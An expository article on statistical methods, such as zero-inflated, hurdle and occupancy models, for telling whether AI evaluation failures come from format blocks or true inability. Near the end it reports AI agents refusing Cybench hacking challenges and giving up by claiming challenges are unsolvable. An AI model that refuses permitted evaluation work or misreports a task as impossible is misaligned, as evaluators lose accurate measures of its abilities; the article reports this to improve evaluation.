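As a language model's ability increases, its success rate approaches 1 in the ordinary version but levels off at 1 − π in the zero-inflated version. If π is fixed for each task, the zero-inflated version has the same equation as an item response model with an upper limit below 1, which psychologists use to allow for careless mistakes by able students. Item response models with a lower limit above 0 are more familiar, and allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

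*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to AI. It describes each language model by the skills it has mastered and each task by the skills it requires. A model with all the required skills still fails with some probability, called the *slipping* parameter, and a model that lacks one can still succeed by *guessing*. The slipping parameter sets an upper limit on success, but it covers every reason a capable model might fail, including a faulty grader, an ambiguous question or an ordinary mistake.

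An upper limit and a persistent block also imply different results on retries. Suppose the limit on a task is 0.8. If the cause affects each attempt separately, a very able system will fail about one attempt in five and eventually succeed. If the cause is persistent, one in five system-format pairs will fail every time. With only one attempt per task, the evaluator can't distinguish these patterns and has to assume one when writing the model.

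### A model that gives the zeros the opposite meaning

*The Development of a Zero-Inflated Rasch Model* (Kim and Lee, 2013) combines the Rasch model with zero inflation for tests on which many people score zero. Its example is AIME, where students' average scores from 2002 to 2005 were below 3 out of 15.

Kim and Lee attribute structural zeros to test takers of low ability, and sampling zeros to those of medium or high ability. In AI evaluation, the intended meaning is the reverse, because a structural zero should come from a block and leave open the possibility of high ability. An evaluator who used their model but attributed structural zeros to format could excuse exactly the failures that show true incapacity. The evaluator could not detect this mistake from the final equations, in which the probability of a structural zero depends only on the question. The link between structural zeros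 and low ability is therefore also an interpretation.

Their results also show why a good fit is weak evidence for a separate process. They simulated very difficult tests using the plain Rasch model, with no structural zeros, and fitted both models. The zero-inflated model fitted better in all 18 conditions, even by measures that penalise extra parameters. In one condition with 500 test takers and 30 questions, the Bayesian information criterion (lower is better) was 7,531 for the zero-inflated model and 7,626 for the plain one.

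Kim and Lee take this as support for their model. But they had generated the data with the plain Rasch model, so the better fit can't have come from detecting a second kind of zero. One possible explanation is that they drew abilities from a skewed distribution while the fitting program assumed a normal one, and the extra parameter compensated for some of the mismatch. The two models estimated question difficulty about equally well.

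### Hurdle models

A *hurdle model* also has two stages, but every zero comes from the first, which determines whether the count is zero or positive. The second stage models the size of positive counts with a distribution that excludes zero.

For the hundred tasks, the first stage of a hurdle model estimates a 58% chance that a task has no successes. The second stage uses the 24 tasks with one success and the 18 with two, and again estimates *p* = 0.6. The hurdle and zero-inflated models fit the data identically, but the hurdle model does not divide the 58 all-zero tasks into 50 structural and 8 unlucky ones. It is the more cautious choice if an evaluator wants to describe the data without attributing zeros to a cause.

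Hurdle models can handle data with fewer zeros than a binomial distribution predicts, while the usual zero-inflated model can only add zeros. But with a single attempt per task, every positive count is 1, so the hurdle model's second stage has nothing to estimate.

### Tree models

If the harness records whether an AI system attempted each task, an evaluator can use a *tree model*. The first branch separates attempts from non-attempts, and the second separates right from wrong answers among the attempts. Each branch has its own logistic equation, so the system can have one score for attempting tasks and another for answering them correctly.

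A tree model, like a zero-inflated model, multiplies the probability of attempting a task by the probability of solving it once attempted. With a tree model, though, the evaluator can see whether each zero came from a failed attempt or from no attempt at all. For GPT-5.6 Terra, which refused a third of its Cybench runs, a tree model would estimate a 67% chance of attempting a challenge and a 99% chance of solving it once attempted. A zero-inflated model given only the final scores would have to infer both figures from the pattern of successes.

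Like valid-only accuracy, the 99% is too high for the full set if the filter stopped the harder challenges. A tree model can correct for this by including task difficulty in both branches, provided we can estimate the difficulty of the refused tasks from other systems' attempts.

### Occupancy models in ecology

Ecologists have a close equivalent of the zero-inflated binomial. A survey team that finds no frogs at a pond can't tell whether the pond has none or the frogs were hiding. In 2002, Darryl MacKenzie and colleagues published a method for separating the two cases using repeated visits to each site. Their *occupancy model* has one probability that the species is present and another that a team detects it on a visit if it is present.

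If the detection probability is the same at every occupied site, the equations match those of the zero-inflated binomial. A hundred ponds, each visited twice, could give the same counts as the hundred tasks. The teams would see frogs at 42 ponds, and the model would estimate that 50 have frogs. The other 50 ponds correspond to the blocked tasks, and the 8 ponds with undetected frogs correspond to the unlucky tasks.

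The basic occupancy model makes two assumptions that carry over to AI tests. It assumes that a site's status doesn't change between visits, which in an AI test means that a block persists across attempts. It also assumes that teams never report a species that is absent, which means that a blocked attempt never scores. Multiple-choice tests can violate this second assumption because a blocked attempt may still score by luck.

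Ecologists mostly want to know how many sites a species occupies, and they treat detection as a nuisance parameter. An evaluator interested in ability mainly wants to estimate *p*, so the blocking rate becomes the nuisance parameter instead.

### Use in AI evaluation

A December 2026 search of recent preprints found no zero-inflated model fitted to AI capability scores, but the search was narrow, so published examples may exist. The closest work on AI evaluation tells different kinds of zeros apart by rerunning the tests that scored zero, recalculating scores or reading the grader's explanations.

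*Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026), a study of how to evaluate systems that turn text into 3D scenes, used GPT-4o as a grader. Its software stored a zero if a request failed or it could not parse the reply, so a zero could mean a bad scene or a technical fault. Of the 120,270 stored scores, 2,333 were zero. For an audit of 300 pairs of scores, the researchers reran the 13 zeros up to six times each. Some changed, which suggested a fault, and others stayed at zero, as a genuine rating would. The researchers also calculated how far the result could move under either reading of the zeros, which required no assumption about how common faults are.

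*Omni2Web* (2026), a test of building websites from audio and video, scores refused, empty or unreadable outputs as zero. It also reports every score recalculated using only valid outputs. The leading system stayed the same on all three tracks, and no score changed by more than 2.21. Even on the track with the most unusable outputs, they made up only about 1% of the total, so a statistical model would have had few of these zeros to separate from the rest.

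In *SA-Bench* (2026), AI agents try to reproduce research papers in code, and an AI judge scores how well the code matches each claim. Of 17,892 judgments, 7,034 were zeros, which the researchers sorted by searching the judge's explanations for keywords. In 40.8% of the zeros, the agent had written code that did not match the claim, and in 16.2% it had left a placeholder. Another 8.0% needed outside knowledge that the paper being reproduced named but did not define. Keyword matching is crude, and a placeholder could come from an agent that ran short of time or one that did not know what to write. But keyword matching uses evidence about each failure, which a zero-inflated model fitted only to the scores lacks.

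## When the kinds of zero can be told apart

Fitting a zero-inflated model always produces values for π and *p*, but many other pairs may fit the scores equally well. Whether only one pair fits best depends mainly on how many attempts each task gets, whether blocks persist from one attempt to the next, and how much *p* varies between tasks.

### From one attempt to two

If each task gets one attempt and the evaluator knows nothing else about it, the scores identify only the product (1 − π)*p*, however many tasks there are. Retries don't help if blocks occur independently on each attempt, because every attempt then succeeds with that same probability. A system with π = 0.4 and *p* = 0.75 fails two attempts in a row 30% of the time, as does a system with no blocking and *p* = 0.45, and their results have the same distribution for any number of attempts.

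Persistent blocks are different because they remove whole tasks. If some tasks are unblocked and all of those have the same *p*, above zero, two attempts per task are enough to identify both *p* and π. The hundred-task example relied on this to get *p* = 0.6 and π = 0.5 from counts of 58, 24 and 18.

### The same counts with nothing blocked

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the assumption of a common *p* is usually false. Suppose nothing blocks any of the hundred tasks and *p* varies between them according to a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. With parameters 0.4 and 0.933, the average of *p* is 0.3 and the average of *p*² is 0.18.

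Both attempts at a task succeed with probability *p*², which averages 0.18, so on average 18 of the 100 tasks have two successes. Exactly one attempt succeeds with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which averages 2 × (0.3 − 0.18) = 0.24, so on average 24 tasks have one success. The other 58 have none. The zero-inflated model with 50 blocked tasks gave the same counts.

About 15% of the tasks in this version have a *p* below 1%, but none has a *p* of exactly zero, so all 58 all-zero tasks are sampling zeros. One evaluator could report that the format blocks half the test and the system solves 60% of the rest, while another could report that the format blocks nothing and the system's average ability is 30%. Adding more tasks, each tried twice, would not show which evaluator is right, however many were added.

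Ten attempts per task would separate these two explanations.

| Successes in ten attempts | Half of tasks blocked, *p* = 0.6 on the rest | Nothing blocked, *p* varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 tasks | 33 tasks |
| 1–3 | 3 | 30 |
| 4–8 | 45 | 27 |
| 9–10 | 2 | 9 |

The blocked version has a gap between the tasks that always fail and those that succeed about six times in ten. The beta version has tasks at every success rate, and some of those that failed twice succeed on a later attempt.

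But this rules out only one beta distribution. If the 50 blocked tasks instead had a *p* of 0.001, about 99% of them would still fail ten times in a row. A thousand attempts at each task would produce at least one success on most of them, but on almost none if *p* were one in a million. For any number of attempts, some distribution with *p* close enough to zero will give almost the same results as a class of tasks with *p* equal to zero.

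### Evidence that success rates vary

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek modelled repeated runs on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, the benchmark introduced in *The Tool Decathlon*. They started from a Rasch model, which already accounts for the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, and replaced its binomial distribution with a *beta-binomial*, in which the success probability varies according to a beta distribution. This fit both benchmarks much better. The ranking of agents barely changed, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

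*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, made the same comparison. The beta-binomial version predicted held-out results much better, by 155 units of log predictive density (standard error 21). Repeated passes over the same vulnerability agreed more often than a binomial distribution predicts.

Persistent blocks would also make repeated attempts agree. The better fit shows that a binomial model with only ability and difficulty is too simple, but it can't show whether the cause is blocks or ordinary differences in *p*.

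In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used beta distributions to predict performance over many attempts from only a few. They had 80 attempts per task for 104 combinations of model and benchmark, and fitted a mixture of up to four beta distributions to a few of those attempts. The mixture has no separate class of tasks with *p* = 0. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, a fit to five attempts per task predicted two summaries of performance over 60 attempts with an average error of 1.4 points. Using each task's observed success rate directly gave an error of 13.7 points.

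A model with no structural zeros can predict repeated results well, but this is weak evidence against blocking because a beta distribution can put many tasks' success rates so close to zero that 60 attempts would rarely produce a success. Small benchmarks provide even less evidence. With five attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

### Lessons from counting animals

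Ecologists ran into this problem when estimating animal populations. They trap and mark animals on several occasions, count how often they catch each one, and use the counts to work out how many they never caught. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that if some animals are harder to catch than others, reasonable models can predict essentially the same catches from populations of very different sizes.

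Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, answered that the problem disappears if the analyst assumes one family of distributions for the catch probabilities. The analyst then needs two trapping occasions if all animals have the same catch probability, three if the probabilities follow a beta distribution, and 2*m* if the animals fall into *m* groups with different probabilities. The last rule holds because *m* groups have 2*m* − 1 unknowns (*m* probabilities and *m* − 1 group sizes), while *T* occasions provide *T* − 1 independent relative frequencies of animals caught once, twice and so on, so *T* must be at least 2*m*.

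The same requirements apply to persistent blocks. The tasks with at least one success must determine the distribution of *p*, and the number of all-zero tasks then determines π.

Link's reply, printed with the paper, gave an example in which both families are identified separately but the data can't decide between them. Translated into an evaluation with four attempts per task, it looks like this:

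| | Nothing blocked | One third of tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of *p* on unblocked tasks | Beta(0.5, 1.5) | 0.25 on three quarters, 0.75 on one quarter |
| Average *p* on unblocked tasks | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| No successes | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| One success | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Two successes | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Three successes | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Four successes | 5.5% | 5.5% |

An evaluator who assumed a beta distribution and one who assumed two groups would each get a unique answer and a perfect fit, but one would find no blocking and the other would find that a third of the tasks were blocked. Link pointed out that analysts usually choose a family of distributions for convenience, and that here "the data give no basis for choosing between the models".

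Requiring every unblocked task to have a reasonable chance of success doesn't solve this either. In *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, Link (2004) constructed two distributions in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught during six occasions. They predict identical frequencies for the animals caught but different numbers missed. Another pair remains indistinguishable for up to nine occasions.

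Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, found the problem in real data using occupancy models, the ecological counterpart of the zero-inflated binomial. Observers visited 50 sites 11 times each and recorded tree swallows at 29. Royle estimated how many sites had no swallows under several assumptions about how detection varied.

| Assumption about detection | Estimated share of sites without swallows | Misfit (−2 × log-likelihood) |
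|---|---|---|
| Same at every site | 41% | 224.0 |
| Two groups of sites | 34% | 189.1 |
| Normal distribution of log-odds | 22% | 190.0 |
| Beta distribution | 8% | 190.0 |

The data are clearly inconsistent with a common detection probability. The other three assumptions fit about equally well, but their estimates of the share of sites in the structural class range from 8% to 34%. In Royle's calculations, increasing visits to 10 or 20 generally didn't resolve the ambiguity.

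The outcome was better for some other species. The estimates for catbirds were close together under every assumption that allowed detection to vary, and blue jays showed no sign of variation in detection. The estimates disagree most when detection is usually unlikely and varies a lot. In AI evaluation, this corresponds to a hard test on which the system has a small chance of solving each of many tasks, which is typical of tests for dangerous capabilities.

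Assuming a common probability biases estimates in a predictable direction. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* shows that ignoring differences in detection makes a species seem to occupy fewer sites than it does. An AI evaluator who makes the same assumption would overstate the share of structural zeros, and so excuse too many failures as format-induced.

### A limit on the blocking rate

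Even without choosing a distribution for *p*, an evaluator can rule out some values of π. In the hundred-task example, the expected score is 0.3 and the probability of two successes is 0.18. If a share π of tasks is blocked, the average of *p* on the others is 0.3/(1 − π) and the average of *p*² is 0.18/(1 − π). An average of squares can never be smaller than the square of the average, so

0.18/(1 − π) ≥ 0.09/(1 − π)²,

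which means that π is at most 0.5. The two sides are equal only if every unblocked task has the same *p*. The common-*p* model therefore gave the largest blocking rate that the counts allow. Any rate from 0 to 0.5 fits them equally well, with the average *p* on unblocked tasks ranging from 0.3 to 0.6. These limits treat the counts as exact, so with only a hundred tasks the true range is wider.

*Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) reports a similar result for animal populations. If the model assumes no particular form for the distribution of catch probabilities, estimates of the share of animals never caught converge to the highest lower bound the data can support, which may be below the true share.

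The upper limit on π depends on blocked tasks never scoring, but a lucky guess or a lenient grader can give one a score. *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors* (Royle and Link, 2006) relaxes the equivalent assumption in ecology, that a species is never recorded at a site where it is absent.

Suppose half the tasks in a four-option test are blocked, but each attempt at them still has a 25% chance of scoring by luck, and *p* is 0.6 on the rest. With two attempts per task, the ordinary zero-inflated model would estimate π at about 0.15 and *p* at about 0.50. The estimate of π would be far below the true 0.5 because many blocked tasks would have at least one success.

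### How long a run of zeros can mislead

Some evaluators run many attempts per task to separate tasks that a system can't solve from those it solves only occasionally. *Blind Spots* (2026) ran 32 attempts per task on two sets of command-line tasks. On one set, the small model Tmax-9B solved about 55% of tasks on a single attempt but 84% at least once in 32, so it could solve many tasks that would have scored zero in a single run. The remaining 16% could still include tasks with a small positive *p*, since a model with a *p* of 0.05 on a task fails all 32 attempts about 19% of the time.

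*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) tested this by resampling problems that a model had failed on all 128 attempts. In 128 new attempts at each problem, the model solved about 19.5% of them at least once. An evaluator who had labelled all of these problems structural zeros would have been wrong about nearly a fifth of them.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used at least 16,384 samples per problem for each model, but still warns that with *n* samples, any success rate below 1/*n* will probably look like zero. This may not matter to a customer who will make only a few attempts, but it matters more to a risk assessor if an attacker could make thousands and check each result.

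### Blocked tasks and impossible tasks

Even with unlimited attempts, a task that the system can never solve gives the same zeros as a persistently blocked one, so the structural class contains both. If a share *b* of all tasks is blocked, and the system could never solve a share *u* of the others, the structural share is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*u*.

The scores can at best identify the total number of structural zeros, not how many come from the format and how many from inability. Suppose an evaluator learns that exactly 50 of the hundred tasks produced structural zeros. The format may have blocked all 50, the system may have been unable to solve any of them, or there may be a mixture, such as 20 blocked by the format and 30 beyond the system's ability.

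These cases imply very different levels of ability. If all 50 tasks were impossible for the system, its average *p* over the whole test is 0.3. If the format blocked 50 tasks that were otherwise like the rest, the average is 0.6, or 0.8 if the system would always have solved the blocked tasks. A zero-inflated model's estimate of *p* = 0.6 applies only to the tasks outside the structural class.

Ecologists can sometimes ignore the equivalent problem. Link notes that analysts usually dismiss animals that can't be caught by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. A capability evaluator can't do this, because the tasks with no successes are often the ones the evaluation is meant to find out about.

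### Zeros in Bank-World

In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) gave four AI models eight attempts at each of 25 single-turn banking tasks, such as reconciling accounts or paying suppliers. To fully pass, a model had to meet every scored requirement.

| Model | Tasks with no full pass | Tasks with 1–7 | Tasks with 8 | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6 | 19 | 0 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 42.0% |
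| Grok 4.7 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 34.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 12 | 8 | 55.0% |

The 5 to 8 tasks in the second column are not necessarily structural zeros. A zero-inflated binomial with a common *p* would classify Sol's as structural, because Sol passed 110 of its 160 attempts (69%) at the 20 tasks it ever passed, and at that rate it would almost never fail all eight attempts at a task. But the same model predicts that Sol would pass all eight attempts on only about one of those 20 tasks, and Sol did so on eight. Its success rate must therefore vary widely between tasks.

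A beta distribution with no structural zeros fits the counts better. Fitted to Sol's full-pass rate and its 44.1% rate of passing both of two attempts, it predicts about 4.8 tasks with no full pass and 6.9 with eight full passes. The same method predicts 8.5 tasks with no full pass for Opus, which had 8. With only 25 tasks per model, these checks can't rule out a structural class, but the counts can be explained without one.

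A model can also fail all eight attempts by bad luck. The chance of this is about 6% for a task with a *p* of 0.3 and 43% for one with a *p* of 0.1.

The four models made 32 attempts at one task, SQ-10. All received zero reward and failed the same check on how much the bank could pay a group of suppliers. In a failure that Rupawalla traced, the agent had read the amount already drawn on a loan but left it out of the calculation. In that run, at least, the agent had the information it needed and made a mistake, although the counts alone might suggest a broken task.

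In another task, Gemini divided $40,000 among business partners incorrectly on all eight attempts, while Opus and Sol divided it correctly every time. Grok made the same error on seven attempts, and all 15 failures produced the same wrong payments, consistent with leaving out a $275 receivable. Nothing had blocked Gemini from completing the task, but a statistical model given only Gemini's scores could have labelled its persistent zeros structural, and an evaluator could then have blamed the format.

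### A predictor that belongs in one equation

Information about each task can help separate π from *p*, even with one attempt per task. In *Maximum likelihood estimation in the logistic regression model with a cure fraction*, Diop, Diop and Dupuy (2011) studied the medical version of the problem, in which a patient without an infection may be immune or may have escaped it so far. They used one logistic equation for immunity and another for infection among patients who are not immune.

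They proved that both equations are identified if a continuous predictor affects one of them and not the other, and some standard technical conditions hold. The analyst must also know beforehand which equation the predictor belongs in. Their example is a disease that mothers can transmit by breastfeeding. The length of breastfeeding should affect a child's chance of infection, while whether the child is susceptible at all depends on other factors, such as the mother's infection status. *Zero-inflated generalized extreme value regression model for binary data* (2021) uses the same condition for a model that replaces one of the logistic curves with a different curve.

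In an AI test, the continuous predictor could be task difficulty, if difficulty affects *p* but not blocking. Suppose a parser rejects half of all answers at random. On easier and easier tasks, the success rate would approach 50% and stop there. A weaker system with no blocking could have the same success rate on tasks of medium difficulty, but its rate would keep rising towards 100%. With invented abilities, the two curves look like this:

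| Ability minus difficulty, first system | First system, half its answers blocked | Weaker system, nothing blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 71% |
| 4 | 49% | 95% |

Diop and colleagues prove this by supposing that two different sets of parameters predict the same success rate for every task. One can then rearrange the equation to put the terms for *p* on one side and the terms for blocking on the other. Difficulty appears only on the side with *p*, so if difficulty changes while the format stays the same, the blocking side stays constant and the side with *p* must too. With logistic curves, that can happen only if both sets of parameters give the same equation for *p*, and the blocking equations must then match too.

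This method needs some easy tasks. On very hard tasks, halving the success rate has almost the same effect as reducing the system's ability by 0.69 on the logistic scale. If difficulty exceeds ability by 3 to 5, the two predictions differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an evaluator would need an enormous number of tasks to tell them apart. The method also assumes that an unblocked system would approach 100% on easy tasks. If the system makes careless mistakes on 10% of even the easiest tasks, the estimated blocking rate will include those mistakes.

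### When both equations share their predictors

Evaluators often can't be sure which predictors to leave out, so they may put all of them in both equations. Tomo and colleagues proved that the data can then identify the two equations but not which is which. Let *u* be the log-odds of escaping a block and *v* the log-odds of success once unblocked. The probability of a recorded success is the product of two logistic curves, and its reciprocal is

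(1 + e⁻ᵘ)(1 + e⁻ᵛ) = 1 + e⁻ᵘ + e⁻ᵛ + e⁻⁽ᵘ⁺ᵛ⁾.

As the predictors vary, each of the last three terms grows or shrinks at its own rate. No combination of exponentials with different rates can equal another over a continuous range, so unlimited data would determine all three rates. One rate is the sum of the other two, which identifies the last term. The other two terms belong to *u* and *v*, but swapping *u* and *v* leaves the formula unchanged.

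The earlier hypothetical example shows why the swap matters. In the original version, longer reasoning raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 and π from 0.1 to 0.5. After the swap, *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and π falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the recorded scores are still 0.45 and 0.40. An evaluator who accepts the original version should raise the token limit, while one who accepts the swapped version should conclude that longer reasoning harms the system's ability.

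The theorem guarantees that there are only two solutions if at least one predictor is continuous, but many format features are binary choices, such as JSON or plain text. If all the predictors are binary, there may be more than two solutions. With just two reasoning settings, for instance, infinitely many pairs of π and *p* would produce scores of 0.45 and 0.40.

Tomo and colleagues also found the two mirrored solutions in survey data on self-reported diabetes, where some of the zeros come from people who don't know they have it. In one solution, older people were less likely to have diabetes but much more likely to report it if they did. In the other, they were more likely to have it but less likely to report it. Both fitted the data equally well, but the second is more plausible because diabetes is known to become more common with age. An evaluator may have no comparable knowledge of how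 a format affects a new AI system's ability.

### Why ignoring the blocks can reverse an effect

An ordinary logistic regression with no structural zeros avoids these difficulties but can give a predictor's effect the wrong sign, as it would in the same example. Tomo and colleagues proved that unlimited data would not correct the sign if a predictor that makes success more likely also has a strong enough effect on blocking.

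Suppose the predictor is the length of a system's reasoning, measured relative to its average so that short reasoning is negative and long reasoning is positive. If length has an extremely strong effect on blocking, nearly all the long responses hit the token limit and nearly all the short ones finish. Almost every recorded success then comes from short reasoning, so the ordinary regression slopes downwards even though longer reasoning raises *p*.

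The proof starts from a regression slope of zero and finds which direction of change improves the fit. That direction depends on the average of the product of the predictor and the probability of success. As the effect on blocking becomes stronger, only negative values of the predictor still contribute, so this average becomes negative. Because the measure of fit has a single peak as the slope varies, the peak must be at a negative slope. The proof requires the predictor to average zero whatever the values of the other variables, as it would if the evaluator assigned reasoning lengths at random.

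### Which features affect blocking but not ability

To use the result by Diop and colleagues, an evaluator needs a continuous predictor that belongs in only one equation. Prompt features are poor candidates. As the evidence on answer formats showed, asking for JSON or a long template can change how a model reasons, so these features affect *p* as well as π.

Features that act after the model has finished its answer are better candidates. A stricter extraction rule can't change an answer the model has already written. The sensitivity of an external content filter can't change the underlying model either, although outside evaluators usually can't adjust that setting. A filter that screens only finished answers and has a numerical threshold comes close to meeting the condition.

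Random server faults are another candidate. Server load varies continuously and normally has no effect on what a model would write. But if a busy server causes timeouts, long answers are more likely to fail, and hard tasks tend to need long answers. Load and difficulty then jointly affect blocking, so a blocking equation that omits difficulty would be wrong.

Raising a token limit that the model doesn't know about changes both how often answers are blocked and the success rate among those that finish. The success rate changes because, as Jiang and colleagues found, the balance of correct and incorrect endings varies with length. The simple product (1 − π)*p* therefore fails, even though the model writes the same text until the limit stops it.

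Difficulty could serve as the predictor that affects only *p*, as in the parser example. This assumption is plausible for a parser that fails at random, but not for token limits or for tool calls that accumulate over a long task. It may not hold for refusals either, if the riskiest tasks are also the hardest. The evaluator can't confirm from the scores alone that difficulty has no effect on blocking, so they have to justify the assumption from knowledge of the harness.

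Even a suitable predictor can help identify only the blocking that varies with it. Suppose the share of structural zeros falls from 40% to 15% as server load drops to nothing. The 25-point difference is good evidence that the server was blocking some tasks. The remaining 15% could be tasks the system can't solve, or tasks blocked by something unrelated to load, such as a missing file.

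## Test designs that show whether the format caused a zero

Scores from a single format rarely show whether the system couldn't do a task or something else prevented it, so an evaluator has to change the test or bring in other evidence. The main options are to deliver the same tasks in another format, put trivial tasks in the suspect format, use the logs to label attempts, and repair the harness and rerun the test.

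### The same tasks in several formats

In an invented example, a system scores zero on every attempt at 50 tasks when it has to answer in a strict schema. When it gets five attempts at each task in plain text, it solves 30 of the tasks at least once. If the original zeros came from many attempts per task, the zeros on those 30 depended on the format. The other 20 tasks may be beyond the system's ability, something else may block it in both formats, or it may have been unlucky. A system with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails all five attempts 33% of the time.

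The system needs many attempts per task in the schema. If it had only five, and p was 0.1 in both formats, it would still solve about 20 of the 50 tasks in plain text, simply because it got more tries. The evaluator can avoid this by running fresh attempts at every task in both formats and comparing only the new results.

The design's main weakness is its assumption that the second format removes an obstacle without giving any help. If the second format were a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing would solve about 38 of the 50 tasks at least once in five attempts, more than the 30 in the example. Other kinds of help are harder to notice, such as a prompt that suggests a method or leaves more room for reasoning. A third condition can help separate such effects, as Fan's prose version of the JSON template did.

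A format comparison also can't distinguish a block from a lower p, since both produce zeros that disappear in plain text. The evaluator has to read the original outputs to find out which happened.

Tasks on which the change should make no difference can serve as a control. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* ran the same questions under different output caps. On MATH, a larger cap removed all five execution failures of the most common type in 300 outputs from two DeepSeek models. On ARC, where the Qwen models had no such failures, changing the cap moved accuracy by only 0.44 points across 450 pairs of outputs. This suggests that the cap had little effect there besides cutting off answers.

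The evaluator should also assign formats to tasks at random, or use every format on every task. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much AI graders depend on the wording of their instructions, at first rotated pairs of prompt templates through the items in a fixed order instead. Correct and incorrect answers alternated in step with the rotation, so each template pair appeared only with correct answers or only with incorrect ones. A grader that always returned the same verdict would have seemed to strongly prefer some templates. None of the checks in place at the time caught the fault.

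### Trivial tasks in the same format

If a task is so easy that p is practically 1, the expected score (1 − π)p is about 1 − π. An evaluator can therefore estimate the blocking rate with control tasks, such as copying a given number into the answer schema or using a tool to read a one-line file.

For example, suppose a system succeeds on 184 of 200 control tasks. The estimate of π, the chance that the format forces a zero, is then 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. If the system scores 46% on the real test in the same format, then p, its success rate when the format doesn't interfere, is about 0.46/0.92, or 50%. Unlike a format comparison, this method doesn't require a second format, which might itself help the system.

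The calculation assumes that real tasks are blocked as often as trivial ones, which is often false. If 1% of tool calls are malformed and any malformed call ends the run, a control task with one call is blocked 1% of the time, while a real task with 50 calls is blocked 39% of the time. ARC, though far from trivial, would have had the same problem as a control for MATH, because the Qwen models always gave an available answer on ARC but not on MATH.

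The blocking rate can also jump suddenly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how well models carry out long tasks, tracked the share of answers that lacked the required tags or a valid integer inside them. These errors were a minor cause of failure in most settings, but in one of the more demanding settings, the share for Gemma3 12B jumped to 100%. The conversation had filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so short control tasks would not have revealed the problem.

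Better controls are as long as the real tasks but easier. The evaluator could give the system a finished solution and ask it to copy all of it into the schema, or give it a list of 50 tool calls to make in order. Failures on these tasks would mostly come from the format, though a very long copying task is no longer trivial. Refusals depend on subject matter rather than length, so harmless control tasks provide little evidence of how often a filter will block a cybersecurity test.

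A control can also check whether blocked attempts score zero. *JudgeSense* recommends reporting "what nothing scores" on a benchmark. An evaluator can measure this by submitting empty or constant answers to the grader and calculating the share that earn a point. If the share is 25%, as expected when submitting a fixed letter on a four-option test, the model of blocking needs to allow for lucky guesses.

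### Labels from logs

An evaluator can read the logs of the original test and label each attempt as blocked or not, without running new tests. Long agent runs take too long to label by hand, so evaluators increasingly use *scanners*, programs or language models that search transcripts for a particular kind of event.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its procedure with a run of Cybench in which agents made ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges and scored unexpectedly low. The paper's contributors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They read some of the transcripts and found agents that called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few of these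 cases but missed refusals that were worded differently.

They replaced it with a language model that classifies each transcript as no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. They compared the results with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. The model's F1 score for detecting whether the agent refused was 0.998. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) The model chose the right category out of the four 99.0% of the time. It is unclear from the paper whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 produced these figures.

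After seeing the results, Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that give up and claim the challenge is unsolvable. This makes sense for finding agents that didn't try, but an evaluator who counted every such case as a blocked attempt would miss some true incapacity.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested four scanners on harder judgements, including one for tool failures and one for ambiguous answer formats. They tried GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scanning model. They refined the scanners on one set of transcripts, supplemented with deliberately broken tasks, then froze them and ran them on a separate test set. Human reviewers graded each problem from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a clear fault that changes whether attempts pass), and a grade of 2 or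 more counted as a fault.

Faults were rare, so a random sample would have contained few. Mohl and colleagues instead aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted each one by the number of similar transcripts it represented. GPT-5.4 flagged nine of the ten tool failures that the reviewers confirmed. Its estimated *sensitivity*, the share of real faults it catches, is 0.74 rather than 0.9 because the one it missed came from the large unflagged group, where each reviewed transcript represents many others. *Specificity* is the share of sound transcripts that a scanner correctly leaves unflagged.

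| Fault | Scanning model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Ambiguous answer format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Ambiguous answer format | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

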